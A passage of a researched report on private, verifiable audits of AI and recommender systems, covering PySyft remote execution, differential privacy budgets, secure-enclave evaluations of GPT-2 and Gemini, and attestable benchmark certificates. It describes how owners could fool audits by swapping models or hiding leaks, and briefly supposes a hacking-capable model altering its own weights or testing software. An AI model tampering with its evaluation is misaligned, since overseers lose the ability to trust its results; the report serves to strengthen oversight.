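5. If the owner approves, the program runs on the real data, which never leaves the owner's infrastructure.
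6. The researcher receives the result, usually with some noise added to protect users.

Mock data lets the researcher find mistakes without taking up a reviewer's time. Suppose a program sorts videos into ten groups by how suggestive they are and calculates the average number of recommendations in each group. A run on mock data will immediately expose a misspelt column name or a division by zero, even though the averages it produces are meaningless.

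OpenMined wanted to avoid three older ways of giving researchers access. A copy of the model may need a lot of computing power and can come to differ from the version that users get. Requiring auditors to travel to the company limits who can do the work and when. A company that builds a special interface for auditors decides in advance what they can ask. With PySyft, researchers can submit any analysis they can write in Python, but the owner must approve it. According to Beers and Toner, the arrangement also removed the need for extensive legal review, because the researchers never saw the data.

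### Differential privacy and privacy budgets

A researcher who never sees the data can still learn about one person by comparing results, such as the average income of 100 users and the average for 99 of them. LinkedIn therefore required the researchers to use OpenDP, an open-source library for differential privacy, and LinkedIn's data managers set the privacy budgets.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect what the researcher sees. Let M be the procedure that produces a noisy answer, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M satisfies the definition with privacy parameter ε if, for every set S of possible answers,

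P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so including a person's data can make any given answer at most about 11% more likely.

An invented example shows how much noise this takes. A researcher asks how many users saw a post about cryptocurrency at the top of their feed on a certain day, and the true answer is 4,210. Adding or removing one person changes this count by at most 1, which is called its sensitivity. The usual method adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero. Its spread depends on its scale:

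scale = sensitivity / ε = 1 / 0.1 = 10

With a scale of 10, the noise is smaller than 7 about half the time and smaller than 30 about 95% of the time. The researcher might receive 4,203, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose.

If the researcher counts sessions instead of users, and one user can contribute up to 50 rows, that user's data can change the count by 50, so the scale of the noise rises to 500. The noise will then exceed 1,500 about one time in twenty. An error that large would ruin a count of 4,210 but hardly matter in a count of 4 million. The server also has to enforce the limit of 50, for example by ignoring any further rows from the same user, or the noise will be too small to protect the heaviest users.

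Each row of LinkedIn's data represented a session, so a frequent visitor could have many rows. The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on whether the noise hid a whole user or only a single row, and OpenDP's description of the pilot doesn't include this detail. If noise with ε = 0.1 hides one row, the guarantee for someone with 50 rows weakens to ε = 5. The limit on how much likelier that person's data can make any given answer then rises from a factor of 1.11 to about 148.

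A researcher could cancel out the noise by asking the same question hundreds of times and averaging the answers. A privacy budget prevents this by capping the total of all the ε values. Twenty queries at 0.1 each use up a budget of 2, after which the server accepts no more. The researcher could instead use the whole budget on one very precise answer. An owner can therefore restrict an audit severely by setting a small budget, without rejecting any particular question.

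### The data and the findings

Four external researchers sent queries to the two platforms. The first compiled basic statistics on both datasets for the others to build on. LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows, each showing the top-ranked post in a user's feed in one session.

In the Dailymotion study, researchers asked whether the site's algorithms favoured suggestive videos. They compared each video's suggestiveness score with how much the algorithms amplified it, and found that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

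Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia wrote the 2024 technical report on the pilots, which OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* summarises. On Dailymotion, the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations, so an average video in that group received 27 times as many as an average video outside it. LinkedIn distributed content more evenly, but the two datasets aren't fully comparable because LinkedIn's contained only the first post in each session. The researchers also studied how LinkedIn distributes job postings across industries.

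The results are modest, and none of them concerns terrorist content, which was the reason for the initiative. The partners had presented the first phase as a test of the technology, and that test succeeded. They had also planned to study data held by several companies together, which could show how content spreads between platforms, but the report lists this as future work. Most of what the public knows about the pilots comes from people close to them. Bandy and Buckley, for example, have both co-written technical articles for OpenMined.

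### Records of behaviour instead of the model

The researchers analysed logs of the systems' past recommendations. They could not test how a system would rank a new video or examine its weights, which limits what they could conclude about causes. For example, if Dailymotion's algorithm favoured suggestive videos but the people who watch them visited the site less often, the two effects could cancel out in the logs and the algorithm would look neutral.

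*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) argues generally against relying on records of what people see, because these depend on people's own behaviour and on competition between items as well as on the algorithm. Even Twitter's internal study of political content had this problem. It found that the platform amplified the political right and left unequally, but could not determine why. Outsiders with the same data probably could not have determined why either.

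Imana and colleagues would instead let auditors query the relevance estimator, the part of the system that predicts how well an item suits a user. The auditor supplies a test item, such as a job advertisement, and a list of users whose sex or race the auditor knows. The platform scores each user, adds noise to the scores and returns them, and the auditor checks whether they differ between groups. The code and weights stay hidden. In their analysis of job advertisements, the auditor needs about four times as many users to reach the same statistical confidence as without noise, and at most 6.34 times as many.

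That is a small burden for a large platform, though the result is theoretical and the system had not yet been built with a platform. PySyft could support something similar, because its server can connect to a company's internal software as well as to stored data, but the pilots did not do this.

### Noise, aggregation and missing data

In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested whether auditors could still detect unequal treatment of different groups when given protected or incomplete data. They simulated audits of decision-making algorithms, such as one that recommends prisoners for parole.

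Auditors could still measure fairness accurately on a range of metrics when noise was added to each group's totals for differential privacy. Aggregation limited them more than the noise did. An auditor who has only totals by race can't investigate why a gap exists, or check whether it is larger among young defendants, unless someone prepared those totals too. With remote execution, the researcher can submit a second program after seeing the first result, if enough of the privacy budget remains.

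Records with missing information were more dangerous because they tended to make disparities look smaller than they were. Synthetic data, which a program generates to imitate a real dataset, also tended to hide disparities. PySyft's mock data avoids this problem because researchers use it only to test their code, and the findings come from the real records.

Zaccour and colleagues conclude from the direction of these errors that when an audit with imperfect data finds a serious disparity, the real one is probably at least as large. A reassuring result therefore deserves less confidence than a worrying one. They studied decisions about demographic groups, not video recommendations, but the same caution seems sensible for Dailymotion's reassuring result, which came from data the company had selected.

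### The owner's veto and the owner's logs

The review in step four is necessary for security, because a malicious program could print the private table. It also gives the owner a veto over the audit. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment up to early 2025, the owner could reject any question. Even an unused veto can influence research, since people who want approval have a reason to propose questions that won't embarrass the company. A right to publish refusals, similar to METR's right to object publicly to redactions, would at least let outsiders see which questions the owner had rejected.

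The owner also reads the program before running it, so it knows what the auditor is looking for. A dishonest platform could then delete the incriminating rows or return a made-up number. PySyft ran on machines that the platforms controlled, and the pilots gave the researchers no proof that the approved program had run on complete and genuine logs. Beers and Toner mention possible future safeguards against deleted logs and swapped models, and OpenMined was developing a way to keep the researcher's code private. OpenMined has since combined PySyft with enclaves, which can prove what software ran.

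When the owner supplies a model for an audit, the auditor must prove separately that users get the same model. Logs make this unnecessary because they record what the live service showed people, but only for the period they cover and only if they are genuine.

Some checks would take little effort. A platform could publish a hash of each day's log before it receives any questions, which would expose later deletions but not records that it never kept. Volunteers could also save their own recommendations, and the auditor could look for them in the log. If the platform had removed 1% of rows at random, an auditor checking 500 saved recommendations would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^500). The chance would be much lower if the platform had removed only material that few volunteers see.

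### Privacy and trade secrets as reasons to refuse

OpenMined boldly concludes from the pilots in its case study that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". Beers and Toner are a little more cautious, writing that owners can no longer use these concerns as conclusive excuses.

The claim is most convincing on user privacy. LinkedIn let outsiders analyse tens of millions of records of people's activity without handing over any of the records. A platform that rejects a statistical question on privacy grounds should now have to explain why remote execution with added noise would not be enough. Sometimes it will have a good reason, for example when the question concerns a group so small that the noise would swamp the result.

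It is less convincing on trade secrets, because differential privacy protects individuals, not companies. The share of recommendations that goes to Dailymotion's most popular videos is a fact about its business, and noise large enough to hide one user barely changes it. A competitor could learn a lot about an algorithm from enough such figures. In the pilots, each platform could use its review to control which of them were released. A law that removed this veto would therefore revive the trade-secret objection, unless someone other than the platform reviewed the questions and results. The pilots also provide little evidence about owners whose main secret is a model's weights, since the researchers worked with logs.

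The case study's claim about security is weakened by its own warning that PySyft was still under development and not ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. A cautious company could reasonably have refused to run outsiders' code alongside its users' records for that reason. The cost is harder to judge. The planned US$1.5 million is a lot for four researchers at two platforms, but it also paid for free software that others can reuse. OpenMined has since started a programme with Reddit to give researchers access to its data.

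LinkedIn and Dailymotion took part willingly, but better software will not persuade a platform that doesn't want outside scrutiny. Beers and Toner therefore want legislation to require owners to cooperate with important research. They point to the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the National Science Foundation would vet researchers' projects and large platforms would have to supply the data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers a comparable right to data.

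Even then, researchers would need to know what to ask for. Before the pilots began, Knott and colleagues argued that privacy technology could not replace conversations with company engineers, who know what a platform measures and how its systems work. They had found that companies mostly sent lawyers and policy staff to discussions about transparency, and recommended bringing in the engineers under non-disclosure agreements without waiting for the software.

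## Model and test set sealed in one enclave: from a GPT-2 trial to Google's Gemini

LinkedIn and Dailymotion read every program before running it, and the researchers had to trust that the platforms then ran that program on genuine data. An enclave can replace some of that trust with a check of the chip's attestation. In 2024, OpenMined put a model and a set of test questions into an enclave, using public stand-ins for both. It did this again in 2026 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and private questions.

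### Keys and memory encryption

Chipmakers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud provider they do not fully trust. The provider could read a customer's data during processing, or run a different program from the one the customer sent and return made-up results. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before computing on it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, notes that methods for computing on data that stays encrypted were not yet practical for large AI models. An enclave decrypts the data, but only where the provider cannot reach it.

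The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. Trask and colleagues explain in their technical report on the Gemini test that the chip derives a private key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, an attacker could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave.

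The chip encrypts the memory with a different key, which it creates when an enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Someone who removed the memory from the server would find only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk. The hardware also switches off debugging tools, which would otherwise let the operator pause a program and inspect it.

Large language models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are physically separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover the GPU and the connection to it. Nvidia's H100, which OpenMined used in both trials, was the first GPU with its own enclave features. The main processor decrypts the data inside its enclave, then re-encrypts it and sends it to the GPU, which decrypts it in its own private memory. A GPU without these features can also be attached to the main processor's enclave,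 but the data then crosses the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure.

### Measurement and attestation

An enclave's memory encryption doesn't protect data from the program inside, which could copy everything it receives to its author. Nor does it help if an administrator can log in remotely and change the program after everyone has checked it. Enclaves therefore run a modified operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and programs that can send data out only in limited ways.

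The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. Its software includes the firmware that starts the machine, the core of the operating system, the tools that launch programs, and the application itself. A flaw in any of these can expose the data. Before sending a secret, each party needs to know exactly which software is running, and it finds out in four steps:

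1. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the collected hashes, and this signed statement is the attestation.
2. The parties work out which hashes to expect by building the software themselves from its published source code, or by asking someone they trust to do so.
3. Each party checks the chip's signature and compares the hashes. It also gives the enclave a random number to include in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new.
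4. If everything matches, the party encrypts its secret with a public key contained in the attestation. The enclave created that key when it started, so only the software that the party has just checked can decrypt the secret.

Step 2 depends on reproducible builds. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into the file that the machine runs. Compiling the same source twice can give slightly different files because of details such as the date. A reproducible build removes these differences, so everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file and an identical hash. Otherwise, the hash proves that the software is a particular file but not that the file came from the published source. When the build is reproducible, a single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution by publishing it.

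Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that open source code is not enough if one party controls the build. A model owner that compiles the enclave program alone could add a function that reveals the auditor's data. If a reproducible build isn't possible, the other party can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, or both parties can use a program that an independent body has built and vouched for.

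Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers, which are closed-source code from Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since users already rely on the same company to vouch for the chip's signature. Every customer also gets the same code at this level, so a cloud operator cannot use it to target one auditor. The attestation shows the code's version, so users can refuse outdated versions.

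Mistakes in the software around the chip are a practical danger. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits of the enclaves in which Meta processes encrypted WhatsApp messages with AI. The auditors found several vulnerabilities, since patched by Meta, that undermined the promise that Meta could not read the messages. They concluded that any input the attestation does not measure can become a weakness. For example, if the hashes cover a program but not the settings file that sets where it sends error reports, an operator could redirect those reports without changing any hash.

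### Two users of one enclave

The steps above protect one customer from a cloud provider. In an audit, the model's owner and the auditor share the enclave, and they don't trust each other. If the owner supplies both the model and the program that runs it, the auditor's questions go straight into the owner's program. The attestation will correctly give that program's hash, but an auditor who has never read the program learns little from the hash.

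Trask and colleagues begin with a simpler case, the millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on an open-source program that accepts both balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts an enclave with this program, then both check the attestation and send their balances. Each is safe from the other because both have read the whole program and only the balances are secret.

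The PySyft software extends this to audits by requiring both sides to approve all code before the enclave runs it. In the LinkedIn and Dailymotion pilots, only the platform had to approve it. But joint approval works only if both sides can judge the code, and the owner's program for running the model may contain trade secrets, as may the evaluator's program for scoring the answers.

### Allow-lists for hidden code

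The proposed solution lets each side hide parts of its code but restricts what those parts can do. Even an original program consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that contain no trade secrets. Most AI developers get these operations from open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. The owner shows the evaluator most of its program and blacks out the sensitive sections. OpenMined's tool syft-restrict then checks that the blacked-out sections use only operations on an agreed allow-list. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave or write it anywhere it could escape from.

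Suppose the owner has invented a better way to combine the words in a question and wants to hide it. The allow-list permits multiplication, addition and sorting, but not opening a network connection. The evaluator can't see how the hidden section combines these operations, but it knows the section can't send its questions to the owner, because the tool rejects code that uses any operation not on the list. The evaluator can hide parts of its scoring program under the same rules.

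An allow-list restricts where data can go, but not what the hidden code calculates. A section of that code containing only additions and multiplications could still make the model more cautious than the version customers use. The evaluator would then have a valid attestation for a misleading result.

The results can also leak private information. An evaluator's program could, for example, hide some of the model's weights in the last decimal places of a long list of scores. Both sides therefore have to agree on what leaves the enclave as well as what runs inside it. A single rounded score can hold far less hidden data than thousands of full answers.

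### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

The first trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement. OpenMined ran it with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Both sides used public material, so no secrets were at risk. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, instead of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers.

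Each organisation ran a PySyft server that held its asset and a mock version of it. The enclave was on a third machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions, and both organisations reviewed and signed the code. Their servers then encrypted the real assets and sent them to the enclave. Only the researcher received the result, and the enclave deleted the remaining data and shut down. Both sides could check a log of every action. The model's architecture was visible throughout, and hiding it was left for later work.

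The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, about 4% of that time. People spent the rest writing the computation and agreeing to it. Trask and colleagues attribute the 71 seconds mostly to immature software, which ordinary engineering could speed up. They treat the time spent on agreement as their main finding.

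In a later account, Beers and Toner write that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and dataset were in the enclave. If they mean the same run, their figure excludes the transfer and should be less than 71 seconds. "Under two hours" may be a loose upper limit, which would make both accounts correct, or it may cover a longer session with checks, discussion or repeated runs. Neither account breaks down the time in enough detail to settle this, but the first is much more precise and comes from the people who ran the trial.

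Even 28 minutes is probably far too low for a real audit. It excludes the time needed to set up the servers, change each organisation's firewall and get each organisation to approve its participation. The team had planned to assess the approval time but published no figure for it. Nobody had much reason to object, because the assets were public and the test was tiny, but a company with a valuable model would have its lawyers and security staff examine every line.

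Participants also found that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like a web browser's padlock icon, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. Such an icon would save time, but users would have to trust whoever designed it to check the right things.

### The 2026 test of Gemini

In the second trial, both the model and the test questions were real secrets. OpenMined calls this the central milestone that the 2024 trial had not reached, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model separately. AVERI used the AILuminate questions, and the institute used private questions designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

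| | 2024 trial | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, private |
| Test questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, public | Unused AILuminate questions; Singapore's own questions, both private |
| Model supplied by | Anthropic | Google |
| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI; Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |
| Main processor | AMD | Intel |
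| GPU | Nvidia H100 | One Nvidia H100 with 80 GB of memory |
| Attestation verified by | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |

MLCommons keeps a reserve of unused AILuminate questions to replace old ones. Their writers worked under strict non-disclosure terms. AVERI had representatives in the working groups that defined the hazards and decided what counts as a violation, but MLCommons did not share the questions widely even within those groups.

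Google loaded the weights into the enclave at startup. Its model-serving software also ran there and communicated through a channel inside the machine. OpenMined says Google could not see the questions or the answers in either test.

In the Gemini test, AVERI decrypted the answers and graded them outside the enclave. The attestation covers only the software that produced the answers, so anyone relying on the verdict would have to trust how AVERI's staff graded them. In the general design, a program inside the enclave scores the answers and releases only the totals. Both sides could then agree on the scoring rules beforehand, but a program may misjudge answers that a person would understand.

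The test is good evidence that two organisations can run a private model on private questions, but nothing published from it shows how safe Gemini is. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report containing qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, and nobody published a safety score. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) refers readers to the technical report for the findings, but that report describes the method and contains no safety results.

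To help Google fix a problem, AVERI has to describe it in the confidential report, but a detailed description reveals something about the test questions. If AVERI reports that the model gave useful advice on a certain kind of cyberattack, Google learns that the test covers that kind of attack. The enclave can't prevent this, so AVERI has to decide how much detail to include.

AVERI took no payment for the work, according to its director, Miles Brundage, quoted by MINT Research. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. OpenMined lists Google among its early funders, and half of the technical report's thirty authors work at Google. Most of the public evidence about the test therefore comes from people with an interest in its success, although they acknowledge several of its weaknesses.

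The technical report puts the slowdown from using an enclave at less than 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia article about its own H100. The account of the 2024 trial gives the same figure, also from an outside source. Neither team measured the slowdown in its own trial. The technical report names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, as in 2024, but does not say how long they took.

### Google as owner, host and verifier

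The Gemini test protected the secrecy of the questions less fully than its design intended. The allow-list was supposed to cover any code that AVERI could not read, but this would have required Google to rewrite much of the software that runs Gemini so that it used only operations from open-source libraries. The partners decided that this was too much work for the project, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's private code would run without AVERI being able to inspect it or check it against the list. Because the model had to read the questions in plain text to answer them, AVERI was relying on Google not to have hidden anything harmful in the code around the model.

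The operating system, which was part of Google's enclave service, Confidential Space, had a similar gap. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build requires Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce the file. AVERI could compare the running system's hash with the published one but could not rebuild the system to confirm that Google had made it from the published source.

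Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this means others must trust Google more. In their full design, each participant checks the chipmaker's signature for itself and doesn't depend on a central service.

These gaps change the meaning of the usual assumption that an enclave's cloud provider and chipmaker will not collude. In 2024, neither of those companies supplied the model. To read the institute's questions from the enclave's memory, Anthropic would have needed help from Microsoft, and Microsoft would have needed help from a chipmaker. In 2026, Google both owned the model and ran the cloud, so AVERI was trying to hide its questions from one of the two companies that were assumed not to collude.

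The assumption that Google and the chipmaker do not collude still mattered, because Google would have needed help from Intel or Nvidia, or a flaw in their chips, to read the encrypted memory directly. But Google could in principle have exploited the other gaps alone, by putting a leak in the code that AVERI could not inspect or by issuing a false attestation. AVERI therefore also had to assume that Google would not cheat on its own.

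The enclave added little protection for Google, because the weights stayed on Google's machines and remote execution would also have kept them from AVERI. AVERI benefited more, because the enclave made its questions much less likely to end up in training data by accident.

The enclave offered weaker protection against deliberate cheating. Google's staff would have had to plant a leak or falsify an attestation, and risk a scandal, to obtain some safety questions for one of the company's cheapest models. The reassurance comes from Google's weak incentive to cheat, not from the chip, and that incentive might be stronger if the questions contained secrets about weapons or computer security. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind tests to be particularly important for cybersecurity and government evaluations, where the remaining gaps would matter most.

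The technical report also describes no step that links the weights in the enclave to the model Google's customers use, a problem that would remain even if Google closed all of these gaps. AVERI could have sent the same non-secret questions to the enclave and to the public service and compared the answers. This would probably have exposed a completely different model, but it would have been less likely to reveal a slightly more cautious version, since a model's answers can vary between attempts and a public service may add its own filters.

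The gaps in verification look easier to close. AVERI could check the chipmaker's signature itself, or an independent body could run the verification service. The team behind the 2024 trial notes that anyone can run such a service, though users then have to trust whoever does. Google could also restore the separation that existed in 2024 by putting the model in an enclave on another company's cloud, but it would then rely on the enclave to protect its weights from a competitor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this kind of deployment among the main uses of enclaves for model owners, so it would be a fair test of how much those owners trust the technology.

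### Larger models

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fit on a single GPU, but the largest models do not. Trask and colleagues expect leading models to exceed trillions of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 GB, so the weights alone would need thirteen H100s. The parties would then have to verify every chip, and the chips would have to encrypt everything they send each other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover the security of these connections. The Gemini team's next milestone is a cluster of many machines with H100s or Nvidia's newer B200s.

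Encryption hides the content of a message but not its length or when a chip sends it, and such clues are called side channels. The team behind the 2024 trial warns that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal private information about a model, and lists this as an unsolved problem. For example, a regular pattern of bursts might show how the owner has divided the model among the chips, which is part of its design. The risk is small when the owner runs the cluster but larger on someone else's cloud, where the auditor would prefer the enclave to be.

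Enclaves could also support deeper audits than either trial attempted. Programs inside the enclave can read the weights unencrypted, so an approved program could examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers. An auditor normally needs to know the architecture to write such a program. OpenMined is working on what it calls deferred execution, in which the auditor writes instructions that refer to parts of the model the auditor can't see, and the enclave carries them out later. Until that works, owners will have to reveal some of the design or limit auditors to questions and answers.

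Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could help test models that are skilled at hacking. If such a model changed its own weights or the software testing it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. This would require the enclave to keep measuring its contents while the model runs, but the procedure they describe for the trusted computing base takes each hash when the software loads.

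### The agreement between CAISI and OpenMined

The US government has started to explore similar methods. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will use PySyft and later software for evaluations in which the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential, for reasons such as commercial secrecy, data protection or national security. CAISI wants to use what it learns in voluntary standards and in advice on measuring AI's effects, for example on workers' productivity. The announcement does not name a company or model to be tested, or commit CAISI to using enclaves.

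The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026, CAISSI and Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help with either legitimate or harmful work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, as saying it was essential that models had never seen the questions. Scale has already tested about 30 leading models on DualChem, and any test through a model owner's ordinary interface risks exposing the questions.

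## A benchmark certificate that users can check: the Attestable Audits prototype

The Gemini test gave AVERI good evidence of which model it had tested, but customers using Gemini afterwards could not tell whether the same model was answering them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, proposes running the model in an enclave both during the audit and when it serves the public. Every answer would then come with a certificate linking it to the audit's result.

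The design assumes that the owner won't release the weights, that the auditor will show its test only to a regulator, and that neither the owner nor the auditor trusts the company that runs the machines. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the audit code and the questions. The audit then runs in three steps, each in a newly started enclave.

### Prepare, audit and inference

The optional first step, prepare, makes a smaller copy of the model for enclaves with too little memory for the original. The usual method is quantization, which rounds each weight to fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4 GB at 4 bits. The owner checks the enclave's attestation, encrypts the model and uploads it. The enclave compresses the model, computes a hash of each version and sends the smaller one back encrypted. It then publishes an attestation containing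 both hashes, so outsiders know that the enclave made the smaller model from the original, although they have seen neither.

In the audit step, the owner uploads the compressed model, and the auditor uploads its code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted environment that isolates the audit code and the model from the software that signs the result. The enclave releases only one overall result, such as the percentage of correct answers.

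The last step is inference, the ordinary use of a model to answer questions. A new enclave downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own attestation. When the owner loads a model, the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in those earlier attestations. The user then sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer with its own attestation.

| Step | What the attestation binds together | What it tells a reader |
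|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Hash of the full model, hash of the compressed model | The enclave made the second from the first |
| Audit | Hash of the compressed model, hash of the audit code and questions, score | This model got this score on this test |
| Inference | Hash of the model in use, the prompt, the answer, score | The model with this audit record gave this answer |

Each attestation also identifies the enclave's own software. In the published pseudocode for the audit step, the enclave signs the two hashes but not the score, which it publishes separately. The paper's text includes the score in the attestation, and any real system has to do the same. Otherwise someone who controlled the network could publish a score of 95% next to a genuine attestation for a model that scored 51%.

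A certificate for every answer is a much stronger check than occasional sampling. A provider that swaps in a cheaper model on 5% of requests has a fair chance of escaping an auditor who sends 20 prompts. In the Cambridge design, the swapped answers would lack a valid certificate, and the user's software could reject the first one. The same check would also catch the wrong version being deployed by mistake. Users can also keep a certificate to prove to a regulator that the audited model gave a harmful answer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use one in court after an accident to prove that the car's model had passed its audit.

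The certificate covers only what is hashed. That should include the model's weights and code, but the model's behaviour also depends on the system prompt (the instructions a provider places before each conversation) and on settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The prototype used different instructions and temperatures for each benchmark. If a provider can change these after the audit without changing a hash, the model may behave differently from how it did in the audit, even with the same weights. Trail of Bits gave a similar warning about unmeasured inputs after auditing WhatsApp's enclaves.

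The design also protects users' privacy by hiding their prompts from the provider. But providers check prompts for signs of misuse, and they would have to move those checks into the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still copy parts of a model by asking it many questions. A provider that can't read the questions would find this harder to notice.

TikTok has released a similar open-source tool, a project it started in 2024 that now belongs to the Linux Foundation's Confidential Computing Consortium. Sun and Choi's *ManaTEE* describes it as a way to prove a model's performance to a partner, regulator or customer. Both sides agree on an evaluation script, and an enclave on an Intel or AMD processor runs it on the private model. The enclave signs the results together with hashes of the model and the script and a random number that shows the attestation is new. The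 procedure ends when the other side has verified the results, so it does roughly the same thing as the Cambridge audit step and does not show customers which model is answering them.

### The public log

The Cambridge enclaves publish the attestations from the first two steps in a transparency log, a public record designed so that nobody can change or remove an entry without anyone noticing. Users can then look up a model's score without asking its provider, and the provider can't show one certificate to the regulator and a different one to customers. The log also makes it harder for a provider to audit ten versions of a model and report only the best, because each completed audit leaves an entry.

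An owner may still be able to suppress a score it dislikes, because the enclave depends on the host machine for its network connection and the design does not protect against a host that blocks messages. Each enclave publishes an attestation when it starts, before it receives the model. If the log also kept these startup attestations, readers could see that an audit had begun and produced no result, but not which model it concerned.

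Users can't judge the quality of a secret test from its hash. A model owner could agree on ten easy questions with a friendly auditor and get a valid certificate for a perfect score. The regulator therefore has to publish the hash of the approved test, and users have to trust the regulator's judgement because they never see the questions.

Schnabl and colleagues would publish the enclave's own software with its build scripts so that outsiders could check it. For programs that are difficult to build identically twice, a related Cambridge project by Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues proves which source code and build process produced them. Their method added 42 seconds of startup time and lengthened builds by 14%, but required no changes to the programs' source code.

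Few users will check any of this by hand. An app could do it for them, but if the provider writes the app, users must trust the provider again. A browser maker or a consumer organisation would be a better source for the app.

### Speed and price of the prototype

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model whose weights Meta has published, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Nitro, the AWS enclave system, supported CPUs but not GPUs, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions, XSum asks for summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat contains real users' messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies.

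Attestable Audits compared the enclave with three set-ups without enclave protection: one with the same number of processor cores, one with the same hourly cost, and an Nvidia L40S GPU running the uncompressed model.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | CPU, 4 cores | CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
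| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

A token is a piece of text about four characters long. The paper's introduction and conclusion put the cost of the enclave at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its own figures give a much higher multiple:

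5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48

The figure of 21.7 is the cost on an ordinary CPU without an enclave ($2.61) divided by the cost on a GPU ($0.12). The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as that CPU, or about 48 times as much as the GPU.

Most of the extra cost therefore comes from running a language model on a CPU. The factor of 2.2 arises mainly because a Nitro enclave takes its cores and memory from a larger machine and the customer pays for the whole machine, which doubles the hourly price. Encryption and attestation contribute little to it. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the unprotected CPU.

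Schnabl and colleagues expect larger machines to reduce the overhead by a factor of two to five, and they think GPUs with enclave features could lower it to about five times the cost of ordinary GPU inference. They did not test this. Their GPU estimate looks cautious compared with the slowdown of under 5% that the Gemini team cites for such GPUs.

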